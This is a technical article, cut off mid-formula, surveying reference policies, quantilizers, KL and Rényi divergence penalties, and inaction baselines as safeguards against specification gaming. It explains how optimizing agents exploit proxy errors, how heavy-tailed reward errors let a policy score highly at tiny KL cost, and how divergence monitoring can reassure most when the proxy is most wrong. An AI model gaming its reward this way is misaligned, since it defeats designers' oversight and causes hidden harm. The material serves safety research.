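# Choosing and trusting the reference policy for agents that stay close to a default

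## What a reference policy is and what it does for the agent

A reference policy is a default way of behaving that an AI agent is penalized for leaving. In decision theory, a *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. A reference policy might describe what a careful employee would probably do next, or what a text-predicting model would probably write next. Papers also call it the base, default or prior policy. Any safety the agent has comes from this default, but an agent that only followed the default would be no more useful than it. The agent therefore departs from it, ideally just far enough to get its task done.

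The design is an alternative to the standard model of a rational agent. In the standard model, the agent has a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a numerical score, and takes the action with the highest expected score.

### Why not maximize

Maximizing works well when the score covers everything the designers care about, but usually they can only write down a *proxy utility*, a score that approximates what they want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists some of the results. A program trained to play a boat-racing game drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Carey also built three test environments, and in all of them the maximizer did well on the proxy and badly on the real objective. In one, a simulated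 hopping robot earned its proxy score for leaning forward, while its true score measured how long it stayed up and how far it travelled, and the maximizer leaned forward and fell.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, calls this mechanism *extremal Goodhart*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Among ordinary actions, the proxy and the real goal are correlated. But the actions that score highest on the proxy tend to be unusual ones, outside the range where anyone observed the correlation. A weak optimizer doesn't find those actions, so testing one may give no warning about a stronger one.

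Most recorded cases of this kind, like the boats going in circles, are benign, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) concedes. But the paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed, outcome-based proxy ends in catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary score rearranges the world to raise that score. The proof relies heavily on the premise that the world as it stands is worth far more than the world an arbitrary optimizer would make of it. That seems right, but a reader who doubts it has reason to doubt the theorem too. The paper also shows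 that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still yields something of value. Reference policies are one attempt to make an agent that is useful without being catastrophic.

### Aspirations, and the choice they leave open

The other ingredient is the *aspiration*, the level of expected utility that the designers ask the agent to reach, rather than the highest it could reach. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes his notion as behavior organized around an aspiration level rather than an optimum, and adds that it is more than a low-effort approximation to optimizing. For example, the members of SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximize, would rather ask a powerful climate-managing system to keep warming between zero and two degrees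 without lowering global GDP than have it maximize some complicated function of temperature and GDP.

An aspiration can cover several quantities at once. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the example of an agent sent to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent has to make the expected totals fall inside the acceptable set. A single number is enough for most of what follows.

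An agent usually has one or very few optimal policies but a great many that are good enough. For a single decision with *n* possible actions, requiring a given level of expected utility imposes only one equation on the action probabilities, which hardly narrows them down when *n* is large. This freedom makes aspirations attractive, but it doesn't make the agent safe by itself, because some policies that meet the aspiration are reckless. For example, an agent could reach a modest target by building a second agent that maximizes. *New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, calls this objection obvious. The designers therefore need a further rule for choosing among the policies that are good enough, and "stay as close as possible to the reference policy" is a natural candidate.

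Staying as close as possible to a reference policy is, in a sense, still maximization, with closeness as the score. The SatisfIA researchers rule out maximizing any function of the state or history of the world, but in *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* they say they might allow an agent to optimize a property of its own policy, such as its randomness. Distance from a reference policy is also a property of this kind. Dima and colleagues, from the same project, are more cautious. They list deviation from a default policy among several safety criteria and advise against having the agent choose by strictly minimizing any one of them. They would combine the criteria and keep some randomness in the choice, because they think a random adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. An agent that strictly minimizes its distance from the reference policy therefore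 relies more on that policy than they recommend.

### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence: the expected log ratio of the agent's probabilities to the reference's, averaged over the agent's own actions. Write π for the agent's policy and ρ for the reference. Then

KL(π‖ρ) = Σₐ π(a) · ln( π(a) / ρ(a) )

With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the *nat*. Suppose a trading program can either hold its shares or trade them, and the reference holds with probability 0.9 and trades with probability 0.1. A program that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51 nats. One that always trades has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.30 nats, and one that always holds has a divergence of about 0.11. Always taking an action the reference seldom takes therefore produces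 a much larger divergence than never taking it. If the program gives any probability to an action to which the reference gives none, the divergence is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, value the measure because the penalty is high whenever the agent makes likely what the reference makes very unlikely. A *divergence budget* is a limit on the divergence, for one step or for a whole task.

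Among all the policies that meet an aspiration, the one with the least KL divergence has a simple form, the *exponential tilt*:

π(a) = ρ(a) · exp(λ · U(a)) / Z

Here U(a) is the proxy utility of action a, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier λ is the smallest value that meets the aspiration. At λ = 0 the agent follows the reference, and as λ grows without limit it becomes a maximizer. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) derives both extremes for a closely related agent.

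Designers get the same family of policies if they fix something other than the aspiration. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) points out that maximizing utility under a divergence budget is technically the same problem as minimizing divergence under a required level of performance. If the designers instead subtract a fixed penalty per nat of divergence from the reward, the solution is again what *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) calls a tilt of the reference. Which number the designers fix matters for safety. A budget limits how far the agent departs from the reference but doesn't guarantee any level of performance. If the designers set an aspiration without a budget and the task is hard for the reference, the agent departs as far as the task requires.

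A *quantilizer* ranks actions by proxy utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction *q* of the reference's probability, and samples from them in the reference's proportions. With *q* = 0.1, it samples from the top tenth of what the reference would do. Carey notes that at *q* = 1 the quantilizer purely imitates the reference, and as *q* approaches zero it picks the highest-ranked action the reference ever takes. In between, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the reference. This limit is a *ratio cap*, and it also bounds the quantilizer's expected harm at 1/*q* times the reference's.

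A slightly larger example shows how the two designs differ. It splits the trading action into a cautious trade, which the reference policy makes 9% of the time, and an aggressive trade, which it makes 1% of the time. Holding has utility 0, the cautious trade 1 and the aggressive trade 2, and the aspiration is 1.

| Policy | Hold | Cautious trade | Aggressive trade | Expected utility | KL divergence (nats) |
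|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 4.61 |
| Always the cautious trade | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 2.41 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.11 | 9.1% | 81.8% | 9.1% | 1 | 1.80 |
| Hold or aggressive trade, by coin toss | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1 | 1.66 |
| Exponential tilt, λ = 2.25 | 33.9% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 1 | 1.27 |

The last four rows all meet the aspiration exactly. The tilt has the smallest divergence, as it must, yet it makes the aggressive trade 34 times as likely as the reference does. The quantilizer has a higher divergence but makes the trade only about 9 times as likely. If the aggressive trade is the one that crashes the market, the policy closest to the reference in KL divergence is much more dangerous than the quantilizer. Neither design produces the policy that avoids the aggressive trade altogether, because neither has any information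 about harm beyond the proxy utility and the reference's probabilities. If the reference assigns the wrong probability to the aggressive trade, nothing else in either design will correct it.

### Where the idea comes from and who uses it

Researchers penalized agents for leaving a default before they used such penalties for safety. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) describes agents that trade utility against the KL divergence from an initial policy, and mentions still earlier uses in control theory. In that work, the divergence represents the computation needed to make a decision, so an agent with little time or computing power cannot move far from its initial policy. The paper does not claim that this policy is safe.

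Jessica Taylor's 2015 paper *Quantilizers*, written when she was a research fellow at MIRI, relies on the default to keep the agent safe. It appears in the proceedings of AAAI's 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. Its abstract gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor proposes sampling from the top few percent of a distribution that might, for example, weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. A plan that no human would think of then stays improbable however well it scores. According to Carey, this was the first formal proposal for dealing with agents that game their specifications.

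Besides quantilizers, two other lines of work rely on a reference policy. Developers of language models penalize KL divergence from a base model during reinforcement learning. Cohen and colleagues said in 2024 that all the leading models of the time were trained this way. Designers of aspiration-based agents use closeness to a default as one criterion for choosing among the ways to meet an aspiration.

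### Which reference, and why trust it

Four candidates for the reference policy recur in this literature. Doing nothing puts all the probability on a null action, such as leaving a codebase as it is. Acting at random spreads the probability over everything the agent could do. Imitating people uses the distribution of what humans do in similar situations, as Taylor suggested and Dima and colleagues propose. A pretrained model supplies a distribution already learned from a large amount of human writing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes prompting such a model to write as a good and extremely capable person would, sampling several plans, and returning the best.

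The same proposal involves a trade-off between safety and capability. A system that draws a single sample from the reference policy is about as powerful as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the reference policy. Drawing more samples and keeping the best one makes solving those problems more likely, and possibly makes a takeover more likely too.

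Demski and Garrabrant see the appeal of quantilizers, which let designers vouch for a class of actions without vouching for any particular one, much as a person can safely take a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. But the argument assumes a distribution that somebody already trusts, and they ask where such distributions come from but have no answer. They also worry that an operator could keep adjusting *q* for better performance, raising the risk until the system fails, possibly all at once.

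Trust in the reference policy can be misplaced even when the designers chose it carefully, because it may include catastrophic actions. Even careful people occasionally make terrible mistakes. The total probability that the reference policy gives to catastrophic actions is its *catastrophic mass*, and a quantilizer or a tilt may multiply it.

The designers may also have learned the reference policy wrongly. They usually don't have the *trusted policy* itself, the real behavior of careful people, so they use an *imitator*, a model trained to predict what those people would do next. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can stay close to the imitator and still be arbitrarily far from the people. An imitator that reasons correctly from limited evidence must assign some probability to actions those people would never take, because it cannot yet rule them out. An agent seeking a high score can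 exploit that probability.

Finally, the agent may reach a situation that the reference never covered, where the demonstrations offer little guidance about what a careful person would do. More data makes such situations rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which constantly meet unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets.

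## What the safety argument requires of the reference

The argument for staying close to a default is that the reference policy seldom does serious harm, so an agent that differs little from it should seldom do so either. Whether this follows depends on how the designers measure the difference. A limit on the largest ratio of probabilities between the two policies gives a strong guarantee, but a limit on KL divergence gives a surprisingly weak one.

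Both guarantees concern the *hidden cost* C(a) of an action, which is the harm that the proxy utility leaves out. In the trading example, the hidden cost of an aggressive trade includes the damage from any crash it causes. The designers only need grounds for thinking that C(a) is small on average under the reference policy, and they don't need to know its value for each action.

### The guarantee under a ratio cap

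Suppose for now that the hidden cost is never negative. A quantilizer's ratio cap means that π(a) ≤ ρ(a)/*q* for every action. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σₐ π(a) · C(a) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σₐ ρ(a) · C(a)

The left side is the agent's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the reference policy's. Suppose C(a) is 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for all others. If the reference policy takes a catastrophic action with probability *d*, the agent does so with probability at most *d*/*q*. MIRI reports that Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among the strategies that keep expected cost this low.

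The bound describes the worst case. If hidden cost is unrelated to proxy utility, a quantilizer's average cost is no higher than the reference policy's. It reaches 1/*q* times the reference's only when all of the reference's costly actions fall in the top fraction *q* by proxy utility. Designers should probably plan for that case, because exploiting a flaw in the proxy gives an action a high score.

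The same inequality helps answer the objection that an agent could meet a modest target by building a second agent that maximizes. MIRI replies that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of building one, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so.

The inequality also applies to a system that draws *n* plans from the reference policy and returns the best. The system can return a plan only if it drew that plan, and the chance of drawing it in *n* attempts is at most *n* times the chance of drawing it in one. A system that returns the best of ten plans is therefore at most ten times as likely as the reference policy to produce any given plan, which is the same cap as for a 0.1-quantilizer.

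### The guarantee under a divergence budget

A divergence budget limits the average log ratio and leaves individual ratios free. An action can become thousands of times more likely at little expense, provided that it remains fairly rare. To find out how likely a catastrophe can become, sort the actions into two groups, catastrophic and other. The KL divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between their group probabilities plus the average divergence within the groups. The within-group part is never negative, so grouping can only lower the divergence. Marklund and colleagues use the same step in their proof about misspecified objectives. If the agent has a budget of *b* nats, its probability of catastrophe *p* therefore obeys

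p · ln(p/d) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − d)) ≤ b

An agent can reach this limit by scaling up the probabilities of all catastrophic actions by one factor and scaling down those of all other actions by another. An exponential tilt does this when the proxy gives every catastrophic action the same high score and every other action the same lower score.

The table shows the highest probability of catastrophe that each budget allows when *d* is one in a million. The last column gives the corresponding limit for a quantilizer with the same divergence. If the quantilizer's cutoff doesn't split an action, every action it keeps becomes 1/*q* times as likely. Its divergence is then ln(1/*q*), so one nat corresponds to *q* = 0.37.

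| Divergence (nats) | Highest *p* for any policy within the budget | Highest *p* for a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

A KL budget of one nat allows a catastrophe with probability *d* = 10⁻⁶ under the reference policy to reach a probability of 9.5%. A better reference policy hardly helps, because the KL bound depends on *d* only through its logarithm. If *d* falls to 10⁻¹², the limit falls only to 4.3%, whereas the quantilizer's limit falls a millionfold.

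The demands on the reference policy differ just as much. Suppose the designers want to guarantee that *p* stays below 0.1%. With a quantilizer at one nat, they need a reference policy whose catastrophic mass is below about 0.04%, which they might hope to check. With only a KL budget of one nat, they need a catastrophic mass below about 10⁻⁴³⁸, which nobody could verify. In practice, that means the reference policy must never take a catastrophic action.

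Designers could instead shrink the KL budget. If the reference policy's probability of catastrophe, *d*, is one in a million, a budget of about 0.000014 nats keeps the agent's probability within ten times that. A 0.1-quantilizer gives the same guarantee while diverging from the reference by 2.3 nats, which leaves it far more room to be useful.

### When the closest policy is the dangerous one

An ordinary agent with no malicious intent can come near the KL limit. Suppose it has three actions. The reference policy takes a poor action, with utility 0, and a good action, with utility 1, about half the time each. It also has a one-in-a-million chance of taking a catastrophic action, which the proxy mistakenly scores at 100. The reference's expected utility is therefore just over 0.5, and the designers set an aspiration of 0.9.

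| Policy | Poor action | Good action | Catastrophic action | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| Exponential tilt, λ = 0.083 | 47.7% | 51.9% | 0.38% | 0.028 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.556 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0.00018% | 0.37 |

Both agents meet the aspiration exactly. The tilt diverges from the reference policy less than a tenth as much as the quantilizer does, but it is about 2,000 times as likely to cause the catastrophe. About 95% of the tilt's gain in expected utility comes from the catastrophic action, so its ordinary behavior hardly improves. The quantilizer mostly replaces the poor action with the good one, as the designers wanted. For a policy with the tilt's divergence, the KL limit allows a catastrophe probability of at most 0.39%, and the tilt nearly reaches that maximum.

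The result depends in an odd way on how badly the proxy overrates the catastrophic action. The next table varies the proxy's score for that action and keeps everything else the same. The quantilizer's probability of catastrophe stays at about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ throughout.

| Proxy score of the catastrophic action | Tilt's KL divergence (nats) | Tilt's probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00018% |
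| 2 | 0.37 | 0.0016% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.04% |

If the proxy scores the catastrophe no higher than the good action, the tilt is as safe as the quantilizer. As the proxy's error grows, the tilt's divergence only falls, because fewer catastrophes supply the missing utility. Someone who monitored the agent by its divergence would therefore be most reassured when the proxy was most wrong. The probability of catastrophe also falls eventually, but when the proxy scores the catastrophe at 1,000, that probability is still about 400 times the reference's.

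### What the hidden reward must be like

The ratio-cap guarantee assumed that hidden cost is never negative, meaning that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey worked out what happens when that assumption fails. In this framework, an action's true performance is the explicit reward U(a) that the agent is given plus a hidden reward I(a) that it never sees. A hidden cost is a negative hidden reward.

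The reference policy in this setting comes from human demonstrations, which are *k-adequate* if their average hidden reward is at least −*k*. The idea is that a good teacher may leave some requirements out of the instructions but must then follow them when demonstrating the task. Carey compares strategies by their guaranteed performance, which is their performance under the least favorable hidden reward consistent with the demonstrations.

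If no action has a hidden reward above some limit *c*, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

E[U] − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q

where E[U] is the quantilizer's expected explicit reward. When *c* is zero, the last term vanishes and the ratio-cap guarantee remains. When *c* is positive, the last term can be large. Consider a call center that scores its staff by calls per hour, and suppose that the hidden reward is how well they treat the customers. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 imitates only the fastest tenth of the calls. If the other nine tenths have a hidden reward of 1 each, the fastest tenth could average −9 and the staff's overall average would still be zero. Adequate demonstrations on average are therefore no assurance about the part of them that the quantilizer keeps.

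Even so, Carey shows that in this case no strategy whose largest probability ratio to the demonstrations is 1/*q* has a better guarantee than the *q*-quantilizer. A strategy that gives any probability to an action the demonstrators never take has no guarantee at all, because the demonstrations are consistent with that action being arbitrarily bad. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, any single action typically has probability zero under the demonstrations, so an algorithm that picks the one action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations has no guarantee, however heavily it weights similarity.

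The quantilizer loses its advantage if hidden reward has a lower limit, −*c*, but no upper limit. The demonstrations could then be adequate only because of a few actions with enormous hidden rewards, and a quantilizer might discard those actions. Maximizing guarantees the highest explicit reward minus *c*, imitation guarantees the demonstrators' average explicit reward minus *k*, and an intermediate quantilizer can't guarantee more than the better of the two. If hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often, so it can do arbitrarily badly if the hidden reward is hugely negative for the first action and hugely positive for the second.

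These are worst-case results, and in Carey's experiments quantilizers beat maximizers even on tasks where no guarantee applied. The assumption of an upper limit seems mild for catastrophes, because designers who care only about avoiding them can assign a hidden reward of −1 to catastrophic actions and 0 to the rest, which makes *c* zero. The assumption is harder to defend for an agent that must also preserve everything good that people do without being told.

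### Proxies with very large errors

The three-action example has one overrated action. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxies that can overrate an action by any amount. They write the proxy as true utility plus an error, and ask how quickly errors become less likely under the reference policy as their size increases. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example. The normal distribution is *light-tailed*.

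If the proxy's scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. For any *c*, such a policy gives the actions that score above a high threshold *t* a total probability of *c*/*t*, keeping their relative proportions. Those actions contribute at least *c* to the expected score. The divergence is at most about *c*/*t* times log(1/*p*), where *p* is the total probability of those actions under the reference policy, and with a heavy tail this bound shrinks to zero as *t* grows.

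For example, suppose that under the reference policy the probability of a score above x is 1/x². An agent can raise its expected score by about ten or more by giving a total probability of 1% to scores above 1,000, with a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.08 nats. It can do the same by giving a probability of 0.001% to scores above a million, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If the probability of a score above x were instead e⁻ˣ, which is light-tailed, both changes would require a divergence of about ten nats.

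When the heavy tail comes from the errors and true utility is light-tailed, such a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy score while its true utility stays near the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, because the agent in their theorem does no better than the reference policy but not much worse either. Their construction has a worse consequence when applied to hidden harm instead of proxy score. If the harm from actions is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, any KL limit allows policies with arbitrarily large expected harm. A ratio cap still keeps expected harm to at most 1/*q* times the reference policy's.

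Agents with an aspiration are especially exposed to heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent whose benefit from expected reward levels off, so that beyond some point it gains more by reducing its divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, all its near-optimal policies are about as useful as the reference policy. An agent told to reach a fixed aspiration with the least KL divergence has much the same problem. It can always get closer to the reference policy by relying on rarer actions whose reward is more overestimated, so no closest policy exists, and searching for one leads away from real improvement.

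If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility is itself light-tailed but has no upper limit, then true utility rises without limit as the designers relax the KL penalty. Without independence, this result can fail even if the proxy is right on average. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true utility follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad actions, but for middling ones it has a normal error with twice the spread of true utility. Almost all the highest proxy scores then belong to middling actions with large positive errors, so selecting for the highest scores yields an average true utility of zero, the same as choosing at random.

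Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails. They used two open models that score language models' answers, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. They examined the scores of 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 sequences that a chat model generated. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, although the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

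Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored only about two points above the chat model's average and was extremely improbable under the chat model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. This is some reassurance about these two models, but it isn't conclusive, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and the errors probably aren't independent of true utility. They suspect that such dependence explains why other researchers have seen true performance fall under heavy optimization even though reward models look light-tailed.

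### Later work on dependent errors and stricter limits

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, then whatever their correlation, selecting for ever higher proxy scores still raises the goal without limit, even though the proxy becomes less and less informative. The counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that this result doesn't extend to every light-tailed case.

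When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is poorly met, selecting for high proxy scores makes outcomes worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal has a minimum of zero and averages 1, and selecting for high proxy scores drives that average towards zero. With one choice of parameters, selecting for proxy scores above 100 lowers the average to about 0.0001. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in their example, so the thickness of the tail is evidently not all that matters. Designers would also need to know which actions score too high on the proxy. An agent that overstates its results most when it has achieved least would fit this pattern.

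The other response is to replace KL divergence with a stricter measure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

D_α(π‖ρ) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σₐ ρ(a) · (π(a)/ρ(a))^α

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, so a ratio cap is a budget for the Rényi divergence of infinite order. Orders in between penalize large ratios more heavily than KL divergence does, but don't forbid them. Suppose the budget is one nat and catastrophe has a probability of one in a million under the reference. The agent's probability of catastrophe can then be at most 9.5% with KL divergence, about 0.13% with order 2, about 0.001% with order 10, and 0.00027%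 with the ratio cap.

The best policy under a Rényi budget of order α also falls between the tilt and the quantilizer. Zhang and colleagues show that it drops every action scoring below some threshold and multiplies the probability of each remaining action by its margin over the threshold, raised to the power 1/(α − 1). As α grows, the power approaches zero, so the multipliers become equal and the policy approaches a quantilizer. In the three-action example with a catastrophe score of 100, the policy that meets the aspiration with the least order-2 divergence causes the catastrophe about 0.015% of the time, 25 times less often than the tilt and 85 times more often than the quantilizer.

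Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it with a small reward model as the proxy and tracked its progress with a stronger reward model not used in training. To create heavy tails, they raised the proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while preserving their signs, which exaggerates extreme scores without changing the ranking of answers. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. A quantilizer with a fixed *q* uses only the ranking, so it would have behaved identically with the original and transformed scores.

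In another experiment they produced heavy tails without altering the scores. They trained a policy to search directly for token sequences that a reward model overrates, including nonsensical ones. With a KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed a heavier upper tail, and the output's score from a separate reward model first rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the separate model's score levelled off instead.

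These results qualify the reassuring tests from 2024. Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but a policy trained against a reward model doesn't keep producing ordinary text. However, their measure of true quality was itself a reward model in both experiments, so they observed one model's scores diverging from another's. The attack was also somewhat artificial, because the target model scored answers without seeing the prompts.

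A simpler fix is to limit the proxy's scores. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and in the three-action example, capping all scores at 1 makes the tilt as safe as the quantilizer. But a limit can introduce its own error, such as giving a trading program the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Total variation distance

Designers might also consider *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies assign to the same set of actions. It is easy to interpret, since a distance of 0.01 means that the probability of any event is at most one percentage point higher under the agent than under the reference policy. But Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximizes expected utility within a limit on this distance, the only actions it takes more often than the reference policy are optimal ones,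 meaning that they maximize the imperfect utility it was given. This holds even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the people the designers trust.

Total variation distance measures how much probability the agent moves, but not which actions receive it. If the agent made a suboptimal action more likely than it is under the reference policy, it could shift some of that added probability to an optimal action and raise its expected utility without increasing its distance from the reference. An agent that maximizes expected utility within a limit on this distance therefore adds probability only to the highest-scoring actions, which are the ones designers have most reason to fear.

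In the three-action example, an agent that meets the aspiration with the least total variation distance from the reference policy moves 0.4% of its probability from the poor action to the catastrophic one and leaves the good action's probability unchanged. It would do this even if the reference policy never took the catastrophic action. Any finite KL budget would prevent the agent from taking an action that the reference policy never takes, but this guarantee disappears if the reference policy gives the action any probability above zero. When the reference policy takes the catastrophic action once in a million times, the exponentially tilted policy takes it 0.38% of the time, only slightly less than the 0.40% under total variation distance.

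## References that need no data: doing nothing and acting at random

The two simplest reference policies are doing nothing and acting at random. Designers can specify either without collecting demonstrations or training a model, so neither has the errors of a policy learned by imitation. But they still have to decide what counts as doing nothing, or what counts as one action when acting at random, and the agent's safety can depend on that decision.

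### Doing nothing

Inaction is a familiar and often safe default. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a cleaning robot does no harm by standing still. But papers define inaction differently. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume a null action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest an empty string for a system that produces text. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) imagine a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. These definitions can lead to different outcomes, because an idle robot may still block a corridor, and its presence may change how people behave.

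Pure inaction doesn't work as a reference policy for a KL penalty, because an agent that ever does anything else has an infinite KL divergence from it. A quantilizer that uses this reference can only do nothing, since any top fraction of the policy consists entirely of the null action. Armstrong and Levinstein found the same problem with KL divergence when they compared whole worlds instead of actions. A world in which the AI is running has zero probability if nobody switched it on, so the divergence is infinite. They suggested looking for a bounded measure of divergence but didn't settle on one.

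The obvious fix is to give the other actions a little probability. Suppose a coding agent's reference policy leaves the codebase alone 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 100 possible changes, so that each change has a probability of 0.0001. An agent that always makes one particular change then has a divergence of ln 10,000, about 9.2 nats, whether that change corrects a typo or deletes the customer records. Under an exponential tilt of this reference, only proxy utility determines which of the two changes is more likely.

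Making inaction even more dominant doesn't help. Let ε be the total probability of the *n* other actions, of which *m* are catastrophic, and suppose inaction itself is harmless. The catastrophic mass is then ε·m/n, which the designers can make as small as they like. But a quantilizer that always acts must discard the null action, so its *q* can be no larger than ε. The best guarantee it can have is

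(ε · m/n) / ε = m/n

and ε has cancelled. With one catastrophic change among 100, the guarantee is 1%, whether the reference policy acts once in a hundred steps or once in a billion. A reference policy that picked one of the 100 changes at random every time would give the same guarantee. Smeared inaction can limit how often an agent acts, but once the agent does act, its real default is acting at random.

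### When doing nothing is the catastrophe

Inaction is also unsafe in the middle of many tasks. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Going back to the start of the task may not help either, because an agent that takes over from a human driver starts with the car already moving. Naiff and Goel generalize the point to any task that requires a sustained series of actions and in which a sudden interruption does harm.

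Staying close to inaction is then harmful. Suppose the car is approaching a bend, and the reference policy is the smeared one from the coding example, which does nothing with probability 0.99 and gives 0.0001 to each of 100 steering commands. Only one of those commands keeps the car on the road. An agent with a divergence budget of one nat can choose that command with a probability of at most 16%, and a 0.1-quantilizer with at most 0.1%. The quantilizer's ratio cap gives better protection when the reference policy is safe, but it is more dangerous here because it keeps the agent closer to a default that crashes.

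Designers could replace the null action with a safe fallback, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues say that such a fallback is hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues say that writing one from expert knowledge takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible, and they call safe defaults for continuous control an open problem. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) let designers of language-model agents choose the fallback separately for each state, with "do nothing" as one option.

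### Comparing outcomes instead of actions

Much of the experience with inaction as a default comes from research on *side effects*, the unintended changes an agent makes while doing its task. Researchers in this field compare states of the world and pay no attention to how probable an action was. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

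Here r is the task reward, s′ is the state that follows the action, b is a *baseline state*, d measures how far s′ is from b, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Deleting a database changes the world much more than correcting a typo does, so this penalty can distinguish the two actions where the KL divergence could not.

The measure d has to pick out the differences that matter. Krakovna and colleagues use *relative reachability*, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use *attainable utility*. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalize any change in how much it could earn under each of them:

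penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

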